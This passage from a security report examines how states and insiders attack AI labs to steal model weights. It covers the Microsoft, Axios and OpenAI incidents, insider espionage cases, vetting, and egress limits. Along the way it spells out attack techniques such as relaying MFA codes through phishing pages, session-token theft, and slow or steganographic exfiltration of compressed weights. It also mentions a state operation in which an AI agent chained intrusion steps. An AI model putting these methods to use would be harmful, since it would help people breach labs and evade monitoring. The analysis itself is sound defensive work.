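The bigger delay comes before publication, since most of the best-resourced state attacks stay secret. A group's profile therefore covers only the operations it failed to hide. If a technique is missing from the profile of a very capable group, Larkmoor can't tell whether the group doesn't use it or uses it too well for anyone to notice.

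ATLAS is partly an exception. MITRE grades its techniques by the evidence behind them, and the "Feasible" grade covers methods that have worked only in research. A lab can therefore prepare for some attacks before any spy tries them, but only those that researchers have published.

ATT&CK mostly covers what happens on computers and includes little about physical and human methods. MITRE added a technique called Social Engineering in April 2026, but the variants that the security company SCYTHE lists are email spoofing and impersonation, which a hacker can carry out from abroad. CTID keeps a separate knowledge base for insider threats. A lab that uses only ATT&CK could address every technique in it without considering who has physical access to the server room, such as cleaners.

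In Larkmoor's case, a spy hired as a researcher would start at step 6, with his own password and a good reason to be on the cluster, so the first five controls would not stop him.

### Why RAND made its own list

RAND drew on ATT&CK and ATLAS but compiled its own list of 38 attack vectors, apparently to cover a wider range of methods. Twelve of the 38 involve physical access or human intelligence. RAND also included some methods without public evidence, which would not qualify for a database of observed attacks.

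The two lists also serve different purposes. RAND wanted to know which attackers could use a method, so it needed a list short enough for experts to score. They could hardly have scored all 706 of ATT&CK's techniques and sub-techniques. ATT&CK records that a group has used SSH to move between machines, but not how hard it would be for an amateur or an intelligence service to do the same at an AI lab.

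RAND's list of attack vectors is short, so it leaves out detail. It counts "finding and using a single zero-day" as one vector, which is too broad for a security team to write an alert for. A lab can use the list to check that it hasn't forgotten a whole type of attack, then use ATT&CK and ATLAS for more detail on the technical ones.

### How much do known techniques cover?

Defenders can reasonably rely on these catalogues, despite complaints that they lag behind, because states use known techniques much of the time. A sensible intelligence service won't risk exposing a zero-day if a fake login page will do.

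*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking with Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions it recorded fitted existing ATT&CK categories. The accounts included GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage operation that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, fewer than several of the low-risk accounts. Much of its toolkit was open-source security-testing software.

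These figures have limits. Anthropic's team selected accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, and most of the attackers were not known to work for states. The data also cover only what people asked Claude to do. Attackers used Claude to move between machines inside a network in only 54 of the 832 accounts, so the study provides little evidence about the middle of an attack like the one on Larkmoor.

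The categories are also very broad. GTG-1002 used a technique that ATT&CK calls Exploitation of Remote Services, which covers both exploiting an old flaw that the victim forgot to patch and exploiting a zero-day. The perfect fit therefore shows that ATT&CK has a name for almost everything these attackers did, but not that a lab with good coverage would have caught them.

Guru and colleagues also found that ATT&CK had no technique ID for the behaviour that set GTG-1002 apart, in which an AI agent chained techniques together and chose its next move with little human help. A lab that checks only whether it can detect each technique may overlook whether its staff can react before the agent has moved on. Guru and colleagues were discussing such behaviour with MITRE in June 2026, and version 20 of ATT&CK has since added several AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican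 government systems.

Known techniques are still the right place for a lab to start, because a secret method usually replaces only part of an attack. If a spy has a secret way to steal the administrator's credentials at step 4, he still has to read Larkmoor's weight file and send it out. But an OC5 team might have a secret method for almost every step. Against that team, Larkmoor needs controls that work even when nobody recognises the attack, such as hardware that physically cannot send data out faster than a set rate.

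## Intrusion through networks, accounts and suppliers

Larkmoor's imaginary attacker started with a contractor's password, and Russian spies got into Microsoft by guessing a password. A state can also exploit a flaw in the lab's software, use an old account that nobody closed, or tamper with third-party software that the lab downloads.

### Flaws in software

A software flaw can let an attacker run code on one of the lab's machines, usually with the same permissions as the flawed program. If that program only displays public web pages, the attacker gains little at first, but can search the machine for passwords and use them to try to get into other machines. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the software that manages the computers running the models may be only a few steps from reaching the weights.

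Many of the flaws that attackers use already have a fix. When a software maker publishes an update, attackers can compare it with the old version, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose a lab has 2,000 servers and updates 99% of them within a week. The other 20 are still vulnerable, and an attacker needs only one of them to get in. The lab may not know that some of the 20 exist, so a complete list of its machines can matter as much as updating quickly.

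Updates don't protect against zero-days. RAND's experts thought an ordinary state operation would very probably find and use one against an average technology company. A lab that expects state attackers therefore has to assume that some flaw will work, and limit what the attacker gains from it. It can connect fewer machines to the internet and divide its network, so that the attacker needs more flaws to get further and risks the lab discovering each one he uses.

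AI labs constantly change their code for training and running models, so each version gets little testing before the next one replaces it. Installing an update may mean restarting machines in the middle of a costly training run, which gives engineers a reason to put it off.

### Stolen passwords and sessions

An attacker who has stolen an employee's password doesn't need a software flaw to get in, and looks like that employee to the lab's monitoring software. Many companies add a second check, such as a six-digit code from a phone. A fake login page can get around that by passing the password and the code to the real site as the victim types them. Hardware security keys stop this attack because the key checks the site's address and doesn't respond to the wrong one.

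Even a hardware key protects only the login. Afterwards, the site gives the browser a session token, a small piece of data that proves the user has logged in. Malicious software on the employee's laptop can copy the token, and the attacker can then use the account until the session ends. Labs can make sessions short, tie them to one device, and ask for the key again before any sensitive action.

Attackers can also start with people the lab trusts. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes a phishing campaign by TA419, a China-aligned group, against AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. The security company Proofpoint traced the campaign back to at least April 2025. The group apparently wanted to learn about AI development, but an attacker who took over a specialist's email account could also use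 it to send convincing emails to a lab's staff.

Programs have credentials too, and these can be harder to protect. A program that fetches data every night can't press a button on a hardware key, so engineers give it a long secret string, which sometimes ends up in the code or in an email.

### The forgotten account at Microsoft

In late November 2023 a group called Midnight Blizzard began an attack on Microsoft, which was then also OpenAI's main cloud provider. The American and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In guidance for other companies, Microsoft (2024) explained how the group got from a test system to its corporate email:

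1. The group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts. It made too few attempts to trigger a lockout, and sent them through home internet connections so that they seemed to come from ordinary users.
2. One password worked. It opened an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that staff had used for testing. The account did not require a second check at login.
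3. From there the group found and took over an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems.
4. It created more applications of its own, and a new user account to approve them. It then used the old application to give them a role that opens mailboxes.
5. The new applications logged in to the email system, and the group read and copied messages.

Applications log in with their own credentials, so the group could have kept its access even if Microsoft had closed the account from step 2.

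Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began, and disclosed it a week later (Microsoft, 2024). Midnight Blizzard had read the mail of senior executives and of cybersecurity and legal staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. AI labs that investigate state hackers, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, may be targeted for the same reason.

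In its January statement, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the group had reached source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft, and in February it had increased its password guessing as much as tenfold. The stolen emails included correspondence with US government agencies. *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, ordered the affected agencies to replace compromised credentials and search the correspondence for others.

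Microsoft stressed that the attack did not result from a flaw in its products. The company could have stopped the group by requiring multi-factor authentication on the test account, deleting the account, or revoking the old application's permissions. Microsoft says its current rules would require multi-factor authentication if the same team set up the test system today. That helps secure new systems, but not necessarily older ones like the one the group entered.

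The attackers kept switching among a vast number of internet addresses, so blocking those addresses would not have worked. Microsoft's investigators found the intrusion in the email system's activity logs, using what they already knew about the group. A lab that doesn't keep such logs, or has nobody who knows what to look for in them, might have missed it.

Most AI labs are much younger than Microsoft, but they are old enough to have forgotten accounts. Their researchers set up a cluster for one experiment or give an outside tester a login, then move on to the next project. Closing these accounts is easy to neglect because it is dull and nobody's research depends on it.

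### Poisoned software packages

Most modern programs rely on free packages that strangers wrote, and each package may install several others. An attacker who takes over a popular package can run code inside every company that installs it, often on a developer's computer that also holds passwords and keys.

In March 2026 attackers did this with Axios, a JavaScript package for sending requests over the internet. In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), Google's investigators attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group with links to North Korea that they call financially motivated. They base this on the malware, an updated version of one the group had used before, and on overlaps between the servers used in the attack and the group's. They do not say that the North Korean government ordered the attack.

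The attackers began about two weeks earlier by deceiving Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. Solar Designer (2026) copied Saayman's account to a security mailing list. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace (a private chat site) with the company's branding, plausible channels and what he presumes were fake staff profiles. The attackers then arranged a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be an update for the meeting software, and it gave the attackers control of his computer. They took his login for npm, the public library from which developers download JavaScript packages.

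At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published a new version of Axios that also installed a malicious package. Installing this version automatically ran a hidden script, which checked whether the computer used Windows, macOS or Linux, downloaded a matching backdoor, and tried to erase its own traces. The backdoor then contacted the attackers every 60 seconds for commands.

Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another Axios developer spotted the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15, after nearly three hours. Axios normally has more than 100 million downloads a week.

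OpenAI was one of the companies that had installed it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. With the certificate, the attackers could have passed off their own program as ChatGPT and reached OpenAI's customers that way. OpenAI concluded that they probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that they had reached user data or intellectual property.

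OpenAI did not name an attacker in its statement, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* cites experts who blame North Korean hackers for the wider attack. There is no public sign that the hackers were targeting OpenAI in particular, and they may not have known that it used Axios.

OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. Its process identified a tool by a label that can point to a new version at any time, instead of by the fingerprint of one exact version. It also accepted packages as soon as they appeared. A rule to wait one day would have been enough, because npm removed the bad versions within hours. But the same rule would also delay urgent fixes, so a lab needs a way to let those through sooner.

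In May, attackers used another package, TanStack, to compromise two OpenAI employees' computers and steal credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes the stolen credentials as limited. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun rolling out a rule that would have blocked the download, but it had not yet reached those two computers. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, so the company had to replace its certificates again. OpenAI has not said who was behind this attack either.

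Credentials stolen in one such attack can help with the next. Larsen and colleagues warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets may be circulating after the spring attacks. Those attacks also hit LiteLLM, a tool that developers use to connect their programs to AI models. They attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, which used the stolen credentials for extortion. A state could buy some of the stolen credentials instead of breaking in to get them.

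### Rented data centres and outside contractors

Many labs run at least some of their models on a cloud company's computers, which the company's administrators and software control at a deeper level than the lab does. An attacker who broke into the provider might therefore reach the lab's data without passing any of the lab's login checks. The lab can encrypt its files with keys that the provider doesn't hold, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights in memory to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use, through hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated during processing.

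Contractors are a simpler problem. A lab hires them to test models, label data or answer customers' questions, and each one needs some access. The lab doesn't choose the contractor's staff or manage their laptops, and it may not find out quickly when one of them leaves.

In April 2026, a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had announced the model but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. The group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. It guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that provides AI training services. The group seems to have needed both the contractor's access and the stolen information.

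According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in on the day of the announcement and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration two weeks later. By then it had been using the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. The Next Web reported that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating and said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. None of these reports attributes the access to a state.

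The group could send questions to Mythos but is not known to have had a copy of it, and Anthropic could end the access by closing the account. A foreign intelligence service with the same access could still have spent two weeks using Mythos to look for zero-days. The group got in with one insider's login and a good guess, which would not have been difficult for such a service.

### The 2023 breach of OpenAI

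Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported it in July 2024.

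The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. Outsiders can't check this, but if the executives were right, one person working alone got into a chat system that had to be open to many employees and obtained the sort of research secrets a state would want.

### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

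The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported losing any weights in their 2026 incidents. Infosecurity Magazine cites Google research from September 2026 that found Chinese groups targeting proprietary AI models and research, both at AI companies and at organisations that use AI in fields such as healthcare and defence, though targeting a model doesn't mean they obtained it.

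Weights have also leaked after developers deliberately shared them with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the files on the internet forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases a recipient apparently passed on the files, and neither company blamed a state. The leaks show how little control a developer has once somebody else holds a copy.

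The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence that none have happened than it seems, because the incidents that became public were hard to hide. OpenAI had to tell its Mac users to update their applications. The Mythos group showed a journalist that it had access, and whoever leaked LLaMA posted it publicly. A spy who copies a weight file leaves the original in place and has good reason to keep quiet. The lab may not notice the copy, and if it does, it may decide not to disclose it, as OpenAI did in 2023. Even an honest early statement may change, as Microsoft's did between January and March 2024.

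Suppose, for illustration, that spies have stolen weights from 20 of 100 labs. If 30% of such thefts become public, six of the 20 labs appear in the news and 14 don't. Those 14 look just like the 80 labs that lost nothing, so the chance that a lab with no reported theft has had its weights stolen is about 15%, down only slightly from 20% for all labs. If 90% of thefts became public, that chance would be about 2%.

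Nobody knows the true share. It is probably higher for clumsy thefts, and for thefts where the thief offers the model to the public, because researchers might recognise its answers. It is probably lowest for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. According to RAND's interviewees, most of these operations stay secret.

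## Insiders, recruits and false job applicants

A state can get a spy into a lab by having its own candidate hired or by recruiting somebody who already works there. If Larkmoor hires a spy as a researcher, it gives him a laptop, a password and a security key on his first day. RAND's experts thought that even a crime syndicate could probably use bribery successfully against an average technology company, but that only a state could plausibly get its own candidate hired.

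Encryption does little to stop an insider who runs experiments, because his programs need the decryption key. Access controls don't stop him either, since he is authorised. Reading code and moving large files are part of his job, so even his behaviour looks normal.

### How a state recruits an employee

In the Justice Department's 2019 press release *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, prosecutors accused former Twitter employees Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, along with a third man, of supplying Saudi officials with users' private information. The users included dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

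Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) quotes the Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence. A Saudi official met the employee, Abouammo, in London and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later offered for sale online and valued at $42,000. After the meeting, Abouammo began looking up private details of several accounts, including that of an influential critic. The official then paid $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. After Abouammo left Twitter, the official sent another $100,000 and apologized for the delay, and Abouammo asked whether he wanted anything else. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes.

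The watch and the two payments came to about $242,000. RAND assumes an OC4 operation has a budget of up to $10 million, which would cover about 40 such bribes. Leading AI researchers may earn too much to be tempted by cash alone, but a state can also offer inducements such as a laboratory of their own back home. It can also threaten relatives who still live there, or refuse to renew a passport. An employee may not realise at first that he is dealing with an intelligence service, and once he has done one improper favour, the service can threaten to expose him.

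### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. He had previously worked at Meta, as Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, notes. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. ANI's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* relays the FBI's account of what they allege:

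- Before 28 September, Alfozan used a workplace tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and where its executives worked.
- Between 24 and 30 September, a chatbot account linked to his spouse asked how to build, hide and remotely access an audio recorder. Investigators say the account shared several identifiers with his own.
- On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Alfozan had no authority to enter that room, but cameras had filmed him near it several times.
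- On 5 October he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. At about the same time, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag of his.

The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Kanchwala notes that the Justice Department's announcement does not mention any charge against the spouse.

A court filing alleges that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with Alfozan and wanted to hire him for an AI company starting up in Saudi Arabia, the Indian Express reports. This is not an accusation that he worked for the Saudi state. IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder* notes that the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the alleged conduct. The authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times'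 *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). If the allegations are true, he could have been spying for his own advantage or for a state.

OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in that room could have captured plans, research results and talks with government officials without access to the computers that hold those files.

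### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres, so he had legitimate access to confidential documents about them. In May 2022 he began copying some of these to his personal cloud account. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported that, according to the indictment, he avoided detection by pasting material into Apple Notes and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them.

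The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the trial evidence against Ding. Over about a year, he took more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, which supports people who bring their skills to China.

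Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that Ding hid both companies from Google. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting his start-up in China, an intern scanned his badge at Google so that he would seem to be in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but kept the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while uploading the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The talent-plan application came months later, so it was weaker evidence of his intent during the uploads.

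On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day. Sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, while prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

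In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up, the investment programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the department's claim that MiraclePlus gave the start-up seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

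The espionage ruling matters much less for Google's defences than for Ding's punishment. Google lost the same documents whether he was working for Beijing or for himself, and an entrepreneur can bring a state useful technology without being recruited. But the case is a poor guide to how a trained agent would behave, because a professional spy would not pitch stolen technology to investors at a conference. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence department official, told The Wire China that Ding had promoted Google's software in China more blatantly than people in similar cases.

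### Applicants who are not who they claim to be

Anthropic's stock-market filing says the company expects more people to apply for jobs under false identities. The passage Constantin quotes names no country, but the best-documented schemes of this kind come from North Korea. American authorities say the North Korean government sends thousands of IT workers abroad, many to China and Russia, to take remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. Much of their pay goes to the government.

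The worker needs an accomplice in the United States. The employer mails a laptop to the accomplice's address, and the accomplice keeps it switched on. The worker controls it from abroad, so his connection appears to come from an American home. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had kept dozens of these laptops in her house, to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million.

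Such a worker can also do damage once hired. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and the background check found nothing wrong because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 noticed him when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and said he had not obtained any data.

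A lab can stop most of these applicants by meeting them in person, checking them against their identity documents and issuing their laptops at the office. These checks would not catch a researcher with a real doctorate who had agreed to work for his government before applying.

### What an insider-risk programme does

An insider-risk programme is a set of rules and checks that make it harder for staff to do harm and help the lab notice when they try. Before hiring someone, the lab confirms their identity, degrees and past jobs, and asks about outside business interests. It has to ask again during employment about second jobs, foreign payments and conflicts of interest, because staff can become a risk after they are hired. Ding had been at Google for three years when he began taking files. A recruited employee would answer falsely, but a false answer gives the lab a clear reason to act if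 it finds out.

Need-to-know access means that staff can open only what their work requires. Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents he took were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected that defence, but wide access still helps a thief.

AI tools make this rule more urgent. OpenAI kept most of its code in one huge repository. The Indian Express notes that the repository's complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replies that the repository does not contain its weights and that much of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere under strict controls. Internal assistants raise a similar problem, since prosecutors say Alfozan used one to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi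 Arabia. An assistant that can search the whole company should answer each employee only from documents that employee is allowed to open.

For the most sensitive steps, such as copying weights, the lab can require a second person's approval. If one employee in 500 secretly works for an attacker and the lab picks both people at random, the chance that both are disloyal is about one in 250,000. The protection is much weaker if the spy can choose a friend as the approver, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Ding's intern was apparently willing to scan another man's badge. The lab should choose the approver itself, preferably from another team, and show that person exactly what they are approving.

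Behavioural monitoring looks for unusual actions, such as uploads to a personal account or a badge scan in California while the employee is in China. Because spies are rare, most of the people it flags are likely to be innocent. Suppose Larkmoor has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its system flags 80% of spies and 2% of innocent staff in a year. On average it flags 1.6 spies and 40 innocent people, so only about 4% of those flagged are spies. A flag therefore justifies a discreet look at someone's records, but not dismissal.

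Separate offices and meeting rooms keep visitors and most staff away from sensitive conversations, and regular sweeps can find devices hidden there anyway. OpenAI says it found the recorder during a sweep of the room, according to The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*. The recorder had been there about two days, if investigators have the date right.

Travel rules usually require staff to tell the security team about a trip and to carry a spare laptop that can't reach sensitive systems. Border officials who search that laptop will find little. The rules can't stop a foreign intelligence service from approaching an employee over dinner, so staff also need to report strange encounters to the security team afterwards.

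Staff will talk about such encounters only if they don't expect to suffer for it. An engineer whose brother has been threatened by police in their home country may fear losing his project or his job if he reports it. If he keeps quiet, he faces an intelligence service alone. The lab can promise that a prompt report won't count against him, and offer legal help. It can also suspend his most sensitive access without treating him as a suspect. Losing that access makes him less useful to the people behind the threat.

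The programme also needs a plan for what to do when it finds suspicious activity. In December 2023 a Google investigator asked Ding about some uploads, and he said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. OpenAI says it gradually reduced Alfozan's access while it worked with the FBI, and fired him on the day of his arrest. Waiting gives investigators time to gather evidence, but is risky if the suspect can still reach something valuable.

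### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have adopted

The labs have added several of these measures since 2025. Constantin cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". The report is based on people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI's public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board.

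Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. It says it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

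These hires bring experience that few technology companies have. Someone who has recruited agents for the CIA knows how a foreign service might approach employees and which ones it would try first. But former officials lose their legal powers and their access to classified files, so they can't check an applicant against CIA records. The published measures don't show how many employees can access the weights or how often monitoring has caught anyone.

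### The cost of suspicion and the dispute over vetting

These controls slow research. If 200 researchers each wait ten minutes for an approval twice a day, the lab loses about 67 working hours a day, roughly the time of eight full-time staff. Need-to-know rules waste time less visibly, because a researcher may spend a month on an idea that another team has already tried. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them make discoveries.

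Foreign-born staff bear more of the suspicion. Ding came to the United States for a master's degree and Alfozan studied at MIT, but many loyal researchers on whom the labs depend have similar backgrounds. Labs can take a warning from the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and which rights groups accused of singling out scientists of Chinese origin. Many of its cases against academics collapsed. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, with hiding ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. A lab that treats Chinese staff as suspects may drive some of them to Chinese competitors, and those who stay will be less willing to report a recruitment attempt.

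Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. Abouammo was born in Egypt and worked for Saudi Arabia, and Chapman, who helped the North Koreans, was American. Someone with family in an authoritarian country may be easier to threaten, which is a reason to offer them more support. But a rule based on birthplace would miss anyone who just wanted money.

American law limits such rules. Employers generally may not reject applicants because of their national origin, and they may insist on citizenship only in special cases, such as when a law or government contract requires it. They can ask every applicant for a sensitive job about outside work, foreign payments and conflicts of interest. Another law bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests.

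A government clearance check goes much further. Investigators interview the applicant's acquaintances, search government records and keep checking on the applicant after approval. A company can't order one for ordinary commercial work, because the government clears people only for access to classified information. Feith wants the government to help close this gap.

Requiring full security clearances throughout a lab would be a mistake. Clearances normally require US citizenship, so the lab would lose many of its researchers, and they can take months. They can also miss spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. It would be better for the government to help vet the few people, of any nationality, who can copy the weights or change the systems that protect them, and to let anyone it rejects appeal. Hundreds of other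 researchers would still know valuable ideas, which the lab would have to protect mainly through its own rules and its staff's willingness to report concerns.

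## Copying a model by moving its weights or training on its answers

A spy who has reached a lab's weights, whether as a hacker or an employee, still has to get terabytes of data out unnoticed. A competitor that wants only some of the model's abilities can avoid that problem by opening an account, asking millions of questions and training its own model on the answers.

### Why the size of the file helps the lab

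A fast data-centre connection can carry a terabyte in about a quarter of an hour. A lab that watches its network would notice such a burst, so a careful thief sends the data slowly, mixed in with normal traffic. The time he needs is

time = size / (compression × hidden rate)

where the hidden rate is how much he can send per second without drawing attention, and compression is how many times smaller he can make the file first. One terabyte at 100 kilobytes a second takes ten million seconds, or about 116 days. If he shrinks the file tenfold, he needs about 12 days.

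Every extra day gives the lab another chance to catch the intruder. If that chance is 1% a day, he has a 31% chance of finishing the 116-day theft and an 89% chance of finishing the 12-day one. Microsoft took six or seven weeks to detect Midnight Blizzard. In seven weeks at 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder could send about 420 gigabytes, which is less than half of the full terabyte but more than four times what he needs if he has compressed it tenfold.

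An egress limit caps how much data can leave the protected system in a given time, so a thief can't take data out any faster by disguising the traffic. In 2025, Anthropic included egress limits in its ASL-3 measures, a set of stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. A hardware limit, as at RAND's fourth security level, is safer because an intruder who controls the servers may be able to switch off a software limit.

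The cap on outgoing data can be very low for an unreleased model, since only a few researchers use it. A public model needs a higher cap because its answers have to reach customers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, and the model in their scenario is 3.6 terabytes. A single cap for the whole service, set just high enough for the customers, would therefore let the entire model out in little more than a day. The lab can do better by setting a separate cap for each server and compressing the text before it leaves, so that the answers use less of the cap. It also has to check that the outgoing data consists of answers.

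### Where egress limits fail

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and walking out with it. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, so the thief doesn't need to compress the file.

A lab can also make the mistake of capping each machine's outgoing traffic separately instead of capping the total. Large labs run copies of a model on many machines. If each machine can send 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder who controls 50 of them can take a different piece of the file from each and have the whole terabyte in a little over two days. The lab therefore has to apply the cap to the combined traffic from every copy, including backups and copies in rented data centres.

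Labs sometimes need to send huge files, for example when they open a new data centre or give a cloud company a copy of a model to run. Each transfer needs an exception to the cap. An attacker can try to add their own destination to the list of exceptions, or steal the copy after it arrives, where the defences may be weaker. Exceptions should need a second person's approval for the same reason that copying the weights does.

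Even a cap on outbound data that has no gaps only slows the theft of weights, and the lab has to use the extra time to look for intruders. An APT may stay hidden for years, and at 100 kilobytes a second it could copy about three terabytes in one year.

### How far a thief could shrink the weights

Brown and colleagues studied how much compressing a model's weights would help an attacker steal them. In their threat model, an APT has broken into a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights. It cannot carry a drive out of the building, and the lab inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attackers create fake customer accounts and use steganography, hiding pieces of the weights inside innocent-looking answers to those accounts. The lab has a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day, and the attack fails if the lab notices before the last piece leaves.

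Developers often compress models two- or fourfold to make them cheaper to run, but a compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tried this on two small public models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and tested the repaired copies with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

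| Model | Compression | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 times | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 times | 54.9 | 56.5 |
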